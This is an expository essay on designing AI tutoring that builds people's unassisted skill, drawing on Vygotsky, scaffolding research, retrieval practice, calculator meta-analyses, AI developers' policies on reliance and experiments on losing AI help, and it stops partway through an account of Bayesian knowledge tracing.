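# Designing AI assistance that builds human skill rather than replacing it

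## How help can raise performance without building skill

Skill-building AI assistance leaves a person better able to do a task alone. Most assistance aims instead to get the task done. By that standard, a chatbot that writes the email or fixes the code has served its user well, even if the user has learned nothing. Teachers and parents had to choose between doing a task for someone and teaching them to do it long before computers existed. Many of the ideas behind today's AI tutors come from psychologists who watched adults help children.

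A pupil has to add 2/3 and 1/4 for homework. She types the problem into a chatbot, which returns 11/12 along with the working: rewrite both fractions in twelfths, then add 8 and 3. The working makes sense to her, and she copies it down. The next day she has to add 3/5 and 1/4 in a test, without the chatbot. She adds the tops, adds the bottoms and writes 4/9 instead of 17/20. She does not notice that her answer is less than the 3/5 she started with.

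The pupil's assisted performance, meaning how well she does the task with help, was perfect. Her unassisted performance, meaning how well she does it once the help is gone, was nil. Skill here means unassisted performance. Her teacher could not have predicted it from the homework, because a pupil who already knew how to add fractions and wanted to save time would have handed in the same page, and so would one who learned the method by reading the working. The teacher would need to see an unaided attempt to tell her apart from those pupils.

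### What a child can do with help

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1934) thought that the answers a child reaches with help are more useful evidence about the child's mind than the answers the child reaches alone. Intelligence testers of his day threw out any answer that followed a leading question, because they believed that a child can copy anything and that copying reveals nothing about the mind.

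Vygotsky gives the example of two children who both test at age eight, which means that each can solve the standard problems for that age alone. The examiner then gives them harder problems, with help. He may demonstrate a solution and see whether the child can follow it, start a problem and let the child finish, or ask leading questions. With this help, one child can solve problems for twelve-year-olds, while the other gets only as far as those for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and with help the *zone of proximal development*. It is four years wide for the first child and one year for the second, though an ordinary test would rate them as equal. Vygotsky made up the example to explain the idea, and in *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017 translation) he retells it with two seven-year-olds, one of whom reaches nine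 and the other seven and a half.

He meant the zone as a diagnostic tool. Unaided answers show which abilities have already matured, while answers reached with help show which are still maturing. He compared a psychologist who looks only at unaided answers to a gardener who judges an orchard only by its ripe fruit. Teaching can come too early, since nobody can teach a four-month-old to speak. It can also come too late, because a child who starts to speak at three has a harder time than one who starts at eighteen months, despite having better attention and motor control. He concluded that the best time to teach is while the relevant abilities are still forming, and he used the zone to identify that time.

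Vygotsky's test of how far two eight-year-olds could get with help measured the children's own ability only because the help was limited. In *Thinking and Speech*, chapter 6, he points out that a master's demonstration won't get someone who can't play chess through a match, and that showing someone how to solve a differential equation doesn't help if they know no higher mathematics. The children in his test still had to solve the problems themselves. If a chatbot gave them finished answers, both would "reach" the level of a twelve-year-old, or even an eighteen-year-old, but the examiner would be measuring the chatbot's ability.

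Seth Chaiklin (2003), in *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction*, objected to educators applying the zone to any skill. On his reading, Vygotsky was describing how a child develops as a whole from one age period to the next, and people who help someone master a particular task should use another term. Vygotsky's own writing supports this reading fairly well. He distinguished learning to write or do arithmetic, which he thought reorganises a child's mind, from teaching an adult to type or ride a bicycle, which adds a skill and changes little else. The theory therefore probably covers school fractions but not most job training.

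Designers of tutoring software mostly use "zone of proximal development" in a looser sense, to mean the tasks that a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. Those tasks are a sensible target for teaching, but this definition doesn't imply Vygotsky's stronger claim that what a child does with guidance today, he will do independently tomorrow. Vygotsky proposed that as a law of child development, and it needs to be tested for adults and for pupils using chatbots.

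### Scaffolding

The more common word among designers is *scaffolding*, meaning temporary help that lets learners do what they cannot yet do alone, adjusted to the learner and later removed. Vygotsky never used the term, which comes from Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976). *The role of tutoring in problem solving* describes a tutor working one at a time with thirty children aged three, four and five. The children had to build a pyramid out of 21 interlocking wooden blocks, which they could not do unaided. The tutor let each child do as much as possible and stepped in when the child got stuck. Her help varied with age. She spent much of her effort with the three-year-olds keeping them at the task, she corrected the four-year-olds mostly in words, and the five-year-olds needed her mainly to check what they had built.

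The three psychologists used these sessions to identify six functions of a tutor, which Rogoff (1990) restates in *Apprenticeship in Thinking*. The examples below use the fraction problem instead of the blocks.

- Getting the learner interested in the task as the tutor understands it. The pupil may think that the task is to fill in the worksheet.
- Cutting the number of steps, so that the learner can manage the ones that remain. A tutor might say "use twelfths" and leave the rest to her.
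- Keeping the learner moving toward the goal.
- Marking the important differences between what the learner has produced and a correct solution. Here that could be the remark that 4/9 is smaller than 3/5.
- Controlling frustration, and the risk that the learner feels in trying.
- Demonstrating an idealised version of the solution.

A chatbot that prints the full working does the last of these and little else.

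Wood and colleagues argued that learners must be able to recognise a solution before they can produce one, so recognising one may not be enough. The pupil who read the chatbot's working and found that it made sense had recognised the solution, which can feel a lot like knowing how to produce it. Wood and colleagues expected good tutoring to achieve "much more for the learner than an assisted completion of the task". In discussing frustration, they also warned that a tutor who makes things easier may create too much dependency.

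Their descriptive study followed one tutor and had no comparison group, so it describes skilled help well but doesn't show how much skill that help produced. Its reputation for showing more came later. An English edition of Vygotsky's essays appeared in 1978, and Hendrick recounts in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that educators began to treat scaffolding as the practical form of the zone of proximal development. The two ideas are reasonably compatible, but the block-building sessions did not test Vygotsky's theory.

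By the 2000s, people were using "scaffolding" for almost any support, including software that was never switched off. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) argued for a narrower meaning. Scaffolding is temporary support that ends once the child can do the task without it, and it would seem odd for a parent to keep structuring a task that the child had already mastered. If nobody ever withdraws the support, Pea argued, the person and the tool are dividing the work between them, and that arrangement needs a different name.

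Dividing work between a person and a tool is not a problem in itself, and few people mind that they cannot extract square roots by hand. It becomes a problem when someone sets up such an arrangement and believes that it is teaching. Kadir (2026), in *LearnAdapt Praxis*, applies this point to adults at work, where a polished document made with AI does not show that its user could explain or reproduce the reasoning in it. Kadir's training software therefore ends with a fresh scenario, during which it blocks the AI coach and hides the learner's earlier work. The block held in all 120 scripted run-throughs, but no human learners took part, so the test does not show whether the locks help anyone learn. The locks also cannot stop a person from opening another chatbot.

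### Effects with a tool and effects of it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology are improvements in what people do while they are using it. Effects of a technology are the changes that remain in the person after the technology is gone, which the paper calls a cognitive residue. The effect with the chatbot was that the pupil got the sum right. The effect of the chatbot was close to zero, and if the evening's homework was her one chance to practise, it was negative compared with struggling through on her own.

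Salomon and colleagues thought the residue, the skill a person keeps after using a tool, depended on what they called mindful engagement, meaning an effort to think about the task while using the tool. So the same program could improve one person's skill without improving another's.

They also asked whether the residue matters if the tool is always there, since one could then judge the person and the tool together. One of their answers was that computers were far less common than pencils, so people would often have to manage without one. That argument is much weaker now. Their other answer, that people still meet problems and decisions no available tool will handle for them, has held up better. One might add that somebody has to notice when the tool is wrong. A pupil who accepts 4/9 when she works it out herself would probably accept it from a chatbot too.

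### Why effort matters

*Cognitive offloading* means handing part of one's mental work to something outside the head, such as a shopping list or a calculator. It often helps. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026), a review of teaching principles for AI agents, notes that handing over routine work can free attention for harder reasoning. It adds that offloading often slides into "cognitive surrender", where the learner also hands over the analysis that was supposed to produce the learning. The review includes no experiment of its own and gives no figure for how often this happens, but the distinction is still useful. A student learning about common denominators can let a machine multiply 3 by 4 without harming that learning, but misses the exercise if the machine also chooses the denominator.

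The best evidence that the effort itself helps people learn comes from research on *retrieval practice*, or recalling material from memory instead of looking at it again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had students learn a short prose passage over four periods. One group read the passage in all four. Another read it in the first three and spent the last writing down whatever they could remember. The third group read it only in the first period, then recalled it in the other three without feedback. Some students in each group took a final recall test five minutes later, and the others took it after a week.

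| How students spent the four periods | Recalled after five minutes | Recalled after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Reading four times | 83% | 40% |
| Reading three times, recalling once | 78% | 56% |
| Reading once, recalling three times | 71% | 61% |

Students who only reread the text remembered the most after five minutes but the least, by a wide margin, after a week, even though they had gone through it about four times as often as those who mostly practiced recalling it. They were also the most confident that they would remember it. Anyone who judged the methods at the end of the session, including the students, would have picked the one that worked worst a week later.

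A similar reversal occurs when students solve mathematics problems. In *The Shuffling of Mathematics Problems Improves Learning*, Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007) taught college students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Students who practised one kind of solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, against 60% for students who practised them in mixed order. On a test a week later, the first group scored 20% and the mixed group 63%. The experiment was small, but the gap was very large, and the likely reason is directly relevant to AI help. When every problem on the page needs the same formula, students don't have to work out which one to use. The order of the problems gave them a hint during practice that they didn't have on the test.

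Conditions like these slow people down or cause more errors during practice but improve what they can do later. Robert Bjork, a psychologist who studies memory, named them *desirable difficulties*. Spacing practice out over days is another example. He and Elizabeth Bjork explain the effect by distinguishing how easily something comes to mind at the moment from how firmly a person has learned it. Retrieving a fact or a method strengthens the learning, and harder retrieval strengthens it more. Looking at the answer makes it easy to recall for a while, so the next attempt to retrieve it strengthens the learning less.

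A difficulty is desirable only if the learner knows enough to overcome it at least some of the time. A pupil who doesn't know what a denominator is gains little from staring at 3/5 plus 1/4 for twenty minutes, for much the same reason that the non-player gains little from the chess master. So the research doesn't support an assistant that simply refuses to help, but it does count against one that makes every session as smooth as possible, because smoothness during practice is a poor guide to skill and can get in the way of building it.

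### Skill lost and skill never formed

Two people can fail the same unaided task for different reasons. Suppose a bookkeeper reconciled accounts by hand for twenty years and then let an AI system do it for three, while a trainee in the same office has used the system since the first day. When it goes down, neither can finish the month's accounts. The bookkeeper has undergone *deskilling*, the loss of a skill they once had, whereas the trainee never developed that skill.

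A researcher can detect the bookkeeper's loss of skill by comparing their unaided work from before and after they started using the system. That comparison would not reveal the trainee's problem, because the trainee had no earlier skill to lose and may even have improved a little. The researcher would have to compare the trainee with similar people who learned the job without the system, and such people get harder to find once every office has it.

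People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, so regular practice may restore most of the bookkeeper's ability, but the trainee needs teaching from the beginning. Until the trainee has been taught, the bookkeeper is also better able to supervise the system, because the bookkeeper may still sense that a total is wrong.

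## Choosing the skill to build and the test that will show it

Before teaching the trainee in the accounts office, someone has to decide what the trainee should be able to do alone. "Accounting" is too broad to teach or test. The firm may want someone who can reconcile the month's accounts by hand, or only someone who can find the wrong entry in the system's version. These skills need different practice. A designer who skips this decision will probably build help for whatever task the user brings, and won't be able to tell later whether it taught anything.

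### What the person should be able to do alone

The person's own aim comes first. Someone who translates a menu on holiday wants to order dinner, not learn the language, but someone who has just moved to the country may type the same words and want to learn. One person can also have two aims at once. The pupil with the fractions wanted both to finish her homework quickly and to pass the test the next day. Schools complicate this further because they exist partly to teach children things they would not have chosen to learn.

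Some skills are worth having because people need them to check AI's work. Checking can take much less skill than doing the task. The pupil could have rejected 4/9 without being able to add fractions, just by seeing that it was too small. A programmer who could not write a sorting routine can still run one on a few lists and look at the results. But someone who reads no Japanese can check a Japanese translation only by asking another machine. The advice to learn to check AI's work instead of learning to do it therefore makes sense only for tasks where checking takes much less skill.

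Other skills may also depend on the one in question. To simplify x/3 + x/4, a student needs the same common denominator that she needed for 2/3 + 1/4. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) argue that algebra and critical reasoning stay out of reach for people who never master fraction arithmetic and reading comprehension, even though those basic skills look like work for a tool. In *Generative AI hasn’t changed learning*, An, Baumer and colleagues, who teach statistics, data science and computing at liberal arts colleges, make a broader claim. They say generative AI helps experts but does not help novices become experts in the same way, because novices first need a foundation of knowledge in the field. They base this on existing research and educational theory, not on a new experiment.

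Nearly every topic on a syllabus has a defender who thinks everything later depends on it, so teachers can overuse this argument. One way to test it is to let some students use a tool for the earlier topic and see whether they get stuck on the later one.

People can safely leave the rest to a tool if it will be available when they need it and its mistakes are rare or easy to spot. In the accounts office, that probably includes copying figures from receipts into a ledger, but not deciding whether an incoming payment is a sale or a loan, because a wrong answer there looks as plausible as the right one and may go unnoticed until the tax return.

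### The case of the pocket calculator

Schools faced a version of this decision when calculators became cheap in the 1970s. In *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986), Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled the results of 79 studies in a meta-analysis. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils improved somewhat. The exception was grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average pupils.

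Aimee Ellington's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators* (2003) pooled 54 studies. Pupils gained when they could use calculators both in lessons and in tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered pupils' skills.

These results are fairly reassuring about giving pupils calculators in addition to arithmetic lessons, which the schools in these studies mostly went on teaching. They do not show that a calculator could have replaced the lessons. The grade 4 finding fits the idea that a tool does the most harm while a skill is still forming, though one exception among thirteen grades could also be due to chance.

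A calculator also leaves more of the work to its user than a chatbot does. Suppose a tank is 2/3 full and someone pours in another quarter of a tank. To find how full it is now, a pupil with a calculator still has to see that the problem calls for addition and key it in, while a pupil with a chatbot can paste in the whole question.

### What AI companies say about reliance

Chatbot developers have to choose aims for a very large number of people at once, usually without knowing who is a student. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith say that relying on Claude is acceptable when the person would approve of it after thinking it over. For example, a user who needs some code may not want to learn to write it, and that is fine. It is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude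 can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest.

Askell and Carlsmith also warn Claude against paternalism and want it to be open about any help it holds back. So a model tutoring a student may decline to give the answer, but it should not give a deliberately thin explanation and imply that this is the best it can do.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 and made human agency one of its five core values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage closer to the homework problem. OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to consider how users might respond if they thought more deliberately, since they might realise that the harder choice better serves their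 deeper commitments. GPT can raise this point, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has made. On a natural reading, GPT could ask the pupil whether she would rather work through the sum, and should give her the answer if she says no.

So both companies appeal to what the person would want after some thought, and leave the model to work out what that is. A pupil who types in 2/3 + 1/4, for example, may not mention a test tomorrow. A school, or the company that built its tutor, can remove some of the guesswork by deciding that the aim is learning, even when the student would rather just finish. OpenAI's rules make this possible because instructions from an application's developer outrank those of its users. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* illustrated this in 2024 with a developer who sets the model up as a maths tutor for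 a ninth-grade algebra student.

These documents describe how the models are intended to behave. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. A test is needed to find out whether users become more skilled, because even a model that followed its document perfectly might not improve their skills.

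### When to test, and on what

Since skill means unassisted performance, the learner has to take the test without the tool. The designer still has to decide when to give the test and how closely it should resemble the practice.

An *immediate test* comes right after the practice session. It is easy to run, and few people drop out before they take it. But it can overstate learning because it also measures whatever happens to be fresh in the learner's mind. That is how rereading came out ahead at first in the experiment on retrieval practice. It can also understate skill, because people who have just lost a convenient tool may be annoyed or slow to readjust, and some of that could wear off by the next morning.

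A *delayed test*, given days or weeks later, comes closer to measuring what most teachers care about. But more learners drop out before taking it, and those who struggled may be the most likely to. Scores can also reflect whatever else learners did in the meantime. If half the class revises with a chatbot the night before, the test partly measures that revision.

A student who has memorised a routine can do well on both kinds of test. A *transfer test* asks for the same skill in a form that the student has not practised. A student who practised adding fractions might have to subtract them, or explain the mistake of a classmate who says that 3/5 + 1/4 = 4/9. Failure on a transfer test is harder to interpret. If the question is a paragraph about a water tank, the student may fail because she reads poorly. If the new task is too different from what students practised, everyone fails, and the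 results cannot be used to distinguish a good tutor from a bad one.

None of these tests would distinguish the bookkeeper who has lost a skill from the trainee who never had it, if both score zero. A researcher could give both the same short lesson and then test them again. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz recommended something like this for education generally. They thought tests should show how well people are prepared to learn the next thing, as well as what they can do without resources.

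A reasonable minimum for a tutor that teaches fractions would be a short unassisted test before the teaching starts, another at the end and a third a few weeks later, with some unfamiliar problems in each of the last two. Good results on only the test at the end would be weak evidence that the tutor builds skill.

### Why learners cannot simply report what they learned

People's answers about whether they have learned something mislead in a fairly predictable way, although asking is much easier than testing. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (Louis Deslauriers, Logan McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics material at Harvard. Some students heard a polished lecture, while others first tried the problems in small groups. The students who had tried the problems scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test straight afterwards,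 but rated their own learning about half a standard deviation lower. The lecture had felt smooth, and the students who tried the problems took their struggle as a sign that they were not learning.

One cause is that people judge how well they know something while the answer is in front of them. In *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, Asher Koriat and Robert Bjork (2005) had people study pairs of words and predict how well they would recall the second word from the first. People overrated the pairs whose connection is obvious only when both words are in view. "Cheese" and "cheddar" would be an example, since someone who later sees only "cheese" might just as well think of brie or mice. The pupil who reads a chatbot's working with 11/12 at the bottom is also judging their knowledge with the answer in view.

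People predict what they will remember more accurately when they wait a while and then judge with the answer out of sight, as Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky (1991) found in *When People's Judgments of Learning Are Extremely Accurate at Predicting Subsequent Recall*. This is probably because they have to try to recall the answer before they can judge, which amounts to a small unassisted test. A tutor could use this by hiding its explanation before asking whether the student has understood.

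A company that compares two versions of its tutor by asking users at the end of a session which one taught them more could easily ship the worse one.

### Taking the assistant away

Liu and colleagues tested what people could do after they lost access to an AI assistant. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each, and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

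In Experiment 1, people worked on 15 fraction problems. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and get the correct answer immediately. The sidebar was then removed without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems without AI. The lack of warning matters because people who know they are about to lose a tool may start to practise. Everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, so the control group was practising with feedback.

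People could also skip any problem. A wrong answer carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so anyone who skipped had chosen not to even guess. Liu and colleagues used the skip rate to measure persistence.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
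| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3: reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The 0.45 SD gap in Experiment 1 is large, but the way the researchers chose whom to analyse may have inflated it. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. In the AI group, someone who knew nothing about fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The analysis therefore left out the control group's weakest members but kept nearly all of the AI group's.

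The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If the AI group had lost people at the same rate as the control group, about 44 more would have left. If those 44 had solved none of the final problems, the rest of the group would have averaged about 0.75, and there would be no gap. If they had solved one problem in five, the rest would have averaged about 0.69, leaving a gap of about five points. Experiment 1 alone therefore cannot show that there is any harm, or how large it is.

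Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and fixed it in Experiment 2. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This time the two groups lost nearly equal shares of their participants, 11.7% and 12.9%. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and disappeared when the AI did. The AI group still did worse, but the gap shrank to 0.20 SD. Its skip rate was slightly higher, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

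Experiment 3 used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test, and found a gap of 0.42 SD and a clear difference in skipping. The evidence that people solve less once the AI is removed is reasonably good, since the effect appeared in two quite different tasks after the repair. The evidence that they give up more is weaker. It is clear in the reading experiment, doubtful in Experiment 1 because of the exclusions, and missing from the larger and better-designed of the two fraction experiments.

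After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 89% for the few who said they had not used it. People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the results don't establish that asking for hints protects people. The pretest found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed one.

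The groups do seem to have differed. People who ignored the assistant had almost the same experience as the control group, yet they scored 0.89 and the control group scored 0.77. The assistant is very unlikely to have caused that gap. The people who ignored it were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with, although there were only 37 of them and luck may have played some part. Similar differences could explain the good results of those who asked for hints. To find out, a researcher would have to randomly assign some people to an assistant that gives only hints.

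Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people might give up sooner. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. People who never work alone may also not find out what they can do. The experiments tested neither explanation. They also had no delayed test, and the final problems closely resembled the practice ones, so we can't tell whether the effect would last until the next day or carry over to other kinds of problem.

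### How many students a trial needs

Students in a school share teachers, timetables and friends, unlike people in an online experiment, who work separately. Researchers who test a tutor in schools therefore often assign whole classes to it, as in a trial in Turkish high schools, partly because students given the tool would otherwise share it with classmates. Assigning whole classes makes a trial much less informative than its number of students suggests.

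Suppose a researcher has 30 classes of 80 students and gives the tutor to 15 of them. Students in the same class tend to get similar scores, so the 80th student in a class adds less information than the first. The within-class correlation measures this similarity. A value of 0.10, assumed here for illustration, means that a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes. The *design effect* is the factor by which this reduces the useful size of the sample:

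design effect = 1 + (students per class − 1) × correlation = 1 + 79 × 0.10 = 8.9

Dividing 2,400 students by 8.9 gives about 270, so the trial provides as much information as one with about 270 unconnected students. That is less than half the number Liu and colleagues analysed in Experiment 2.

By convention, a trial can reliably detect an effect if it would find that effect 80% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5% when there is no effect. For two equal groups, the smallest such effect, in standard deviations (SD), is about 2.8 × 2 / √N, where N is the total number of students and their results are independent of one another. With 270 students, it is 0.34 SD. If the true effect were 0.20 SD, the size of the harm in Experiment 2, the trial would detect it less than 40% of the time.

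| Design | Students | Equivalent unconnected students | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 classes of 80 | 2,400 | 270 | 0.34 SD |
| 30 classes of 40 | 1,200 | 245 | 0.36 SD |
| 60 classes of 40 | 2,400 | 490 | 0.25 SD |
| 88 classes of 80 | 7,040 | 791 | 0.20 SD |

Doubling the number of classes considerably lowers the smallest effect the study can detect, while halving the size of every class barely raises it. Adding a pretest also lowers it, from 0.34 to about 0.24 SD in the original design if pretest scores account for half of the variation in final scores, both within and between classes.

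Ignoring the classes in the analysis is worse than running a small trial. An analyst who treated the 2,400 students as independent would report an effect about half the time even if the tutor did nothing. Readers of such a trial should therefore check the number of classes before the number of students.

### How much of the research can answer the question

Many studies of AI and learning do not test cause and effect. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on AI and lost skill as largely correlational, drawn from surveys and interviews. A study can fall short, for instance, by asking students how much they think they learned, or by comparing students who chose to use a chatbot with students who did not.

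The number of experiments is growing. In December 2026, Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository*, an online catalogue of studies on AI in education, listed 172 randomized trials. Not all measure whether students learned. One tests a lesson-planning assistant for teachers, and another tests an AI programme for stress, depression and anxiety.

Even sound experiments on learning will sometimes disagree. Some of the disagreement will reflect real differences between tutors, subjects and students, but small trials would sometimes disagree even without those differences. If ten research teams each ran the 30-class trial on a tutor that truly raised scores by 0.20 SD, about four would report a significant benefit.

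## Finding out what the learner can already do

An unassisted test at the end shows whether a tutor worked. The tutor also needs to assess what a learner can already do before it offers help, because help that teaches one person can hinder another.

### Why the same help can teach or hinder

A pupil who has never added fractions can learn a lot from a worked solution to 2/3 + 1/4, but one who already adds them well has to match each line against her own method, which may take more effort than doing the sum. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Help that beginners need becomes less useful as people learn more, and can eventually leave them worse off than no help would.

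Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, tested this on 185 engineering students learning to calculate the resistance of electrical circuits. A pretest split the students into a less knowledgeable half and a more knowledgeable half. Each half included students from three randomly assigned groups. The first group studied a worked example before trying a similar problem, the second tried the problem before seeing the example, and the third completed examples with more and more steps missing. The table below omits the third group and shows average scores out of 12 on test problems that resembled the practice.

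| Prior knowledge | Example first | Problem first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.52 | 10.76 |
| High | 11.25 | 11.84 |

The order that worked better for one half of the students worked worse for the other half, and this reversal was statistically significant. But most students scored close to full marks, and judging by the published averages and spreads, neither row's difference would be convincing alone. The reversal also disappeared on problems with an unfamiliar structure, where both halves scored slightly higher if they had seen the example first.

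Other experiments found larger gaps. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews one on coordinate geometry. Less knowledgeable pupils who studied worked examples did 1.20 SD better than those who solved problems instead, while more knowledgeable pupils who studied worked examples did 0.36 SD worse. The experiment had only 21 pupils at each level, and *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) notes that the 0.36 SD difference was not significant. In another study, trainees learned from electrical wiring diagrams. Beginners did 1.67 SD better when the diagrams contained written explanations, but after intensive training, trainees who had the explanations did 0.44 SD worse than those who had the diagrams alone. Because that study followed the same trainees as they improved, its result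 can't be explained by the experts having been brighter from the start.

The best overall estimate comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises. It pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did about 0.51 SD better with high support than with low support, while learners with a lot did about 0.43 SD worse. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies took place in primary schools, so they are weak evidence about nine-year-olds learning fractions.

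Kalyuga explains the effect through working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Guidance saves beginners from searching blindly for a method. People who already have a method must reconcile it with the guidance, which uses attention they could have given to something new. Danielle McNamara and colleagues explained a similar result with science texts differently. They proposed that knowledgeable readers think harder when a text leaves gaps for them to fill.

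These possible causes lead to different designs. If reconciling two methods harms learning, a button that skips the explanation should fix the problem. If the harm comes from missing the chance to think, some learners will need to go without an explanation they would happily have read.

Some learners know too little to benefit from help. Kalyuga describes a study by Seufert in which the least knowledgeable students could not use the help on offer because they lacked the subject's basic concepts. The students in the middle benefited instead. A tutor that gives the most help to whoever knows least would have given it to students who could not use it.

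### Quick tests and counted hints

An ordinary pretest takes time that a learner could spend learning. Kalyuga and John Sweller developed a faster one, in which the learner sees a problem briefly and gives only the first step. Given 3/5 + 1/4, a fluent pupil might write 17/20 straight away, a less practised one might write 12/20 + 5/20, and a third might write 4/9. In algebra, geometry and arithmetic, scores on these rapid tests correlated with scores on conventional tests at up to 0.92, and the rapid tests took as little as a fifth of the time. They then used the method in an algebra tutor to decide how much of each solution to show. Students improved 0.46 SD more with this tutor than with a version that did not use their results.

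But when two pupils both write 4/9, one may be much closer than the other to getting it right. Pretest scores predict who will score well at the end of a course, but are poor at predicting who will improve the most. In *dynamic assessment*, the examiner teaches during the test to try to measure how close each pupil is to the right answer. Vygotsky's examiner did this informally, but Joseph Campione and Ann Brown's *Linking Dynamic Assessment with School Achievement* (1987) described a standard procedure called *graduated prompts*.

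The tester writes a fixed series of hints for each problem, running from a vague nudge to the full answer, and gives the next hint only when the child is stuck. The child's score is the number of hints needed before he or she can solve such problems alone. The tester then changes the problems somewhat and counts again. For the pupils who wrote 4/9, the series might be:

1. Is 4/9 more or less than 3/5?
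2. Can you add fifths to quarters as they are?
3. Try writing both fractions in twentieths.
4. 3/5 is 12/20, and 1/4 is 5/20.
5. The answer is 17/20.

One pupil may solve a problem after one hint, while another needs four. In Campione and Brown's experiments with letter and picture puzzles, the number of hints children needed predicted their later improvement more accurately than IQ or unaided scores did. The number they needed on altered versions of the puzzles was an especially good predictor.

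A human tester can give this test to only one child at a time, but software can give it to a whole class at once. However, a pupil in a hurry may click through all five hints without reading them, and the hint count then doesn't show how much help he needed. A badly written hint can also make a pupil look less able than he is.

### Ecolab and the zone in software

Luckin and du Boulay (1999) used the zone of proximal development to design *Ecolab*, a program that taught food webs to children aged 10 and 11. The children put plants and animals into a simulated habitat and tried actions, such as having a sparrowhawk eat a thrush. They began with single pairs of food and feeder, then moved on to food chains and whole webs. The program could offer five levels of help.

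The full version of Ecolab stored two numbers for each rule or concept, one for what the child could probably do alone and one for how much help the child would need to succeed. It updated both after every action and used them to choose the next task and the level of help. Vygotsky had measured the gap between what a child can do alone and with help as a single figure, in years of mental age, whereas Ecolab measured it separately for each idea about food webs.

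Luckin and du Boulay compared this version with two simpler ones. One stored only the child's last action, and suggested more help after a failure and less after a success. The other gave no help beyond the simulation. *Reflections on the Ecolab and the Zone of Proximal Development* (Luckin and du Boulay, 2015) reports that the full version produced the largest average gain, but that high-ability children gained most from the version that stored a single action, and low-ability children from the version with no added help.

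The groups were small, so these differences may be due to chance. Still, Luckin and du Boulay suggest that the full version may have misjudged the weaker children. With no help, those children repeated the same few actions many times and seemed to learn by rehearsing them, which the full version did not let them do. The high-ability children did best with a version that let them choose their help, whereas the full version chose it for them. They may have done better because they could choose, in which case their result is little evidence of whether a detailed diagnosis is worth having.

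### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The best-known method for estimating a learner's skill from a series of answers is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*. Albert Corbett and John Anderson (1994) introduced it in *Knowledge Tracing*, for a tutor that taught computer programming. It assumes that a learner either knows a skill or does not, and it keeps a running probability, P, that the learner knows it. It has four parameters:

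- The *prior* is the probability that the learner knew the skill before the first problem.
- The *guess rate* is the probability that someone without the skill answers correctly anyway.
- The *slip rate* is the probability that someone with the skill makes a mistake.
- The *learning rate* is the probability that someone without the skill acquires it while working on a problem.

After each answer, the tutor first updates P using Bayes' rule:

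P after a correct answer = P × (1 − slip) / [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

P after a wrong answer = P × slip / [P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess)]

It then allows for the chance that the learner picked up the skill from that problem:

new P = P after the answer + (1 − P after the answer) × learning rate

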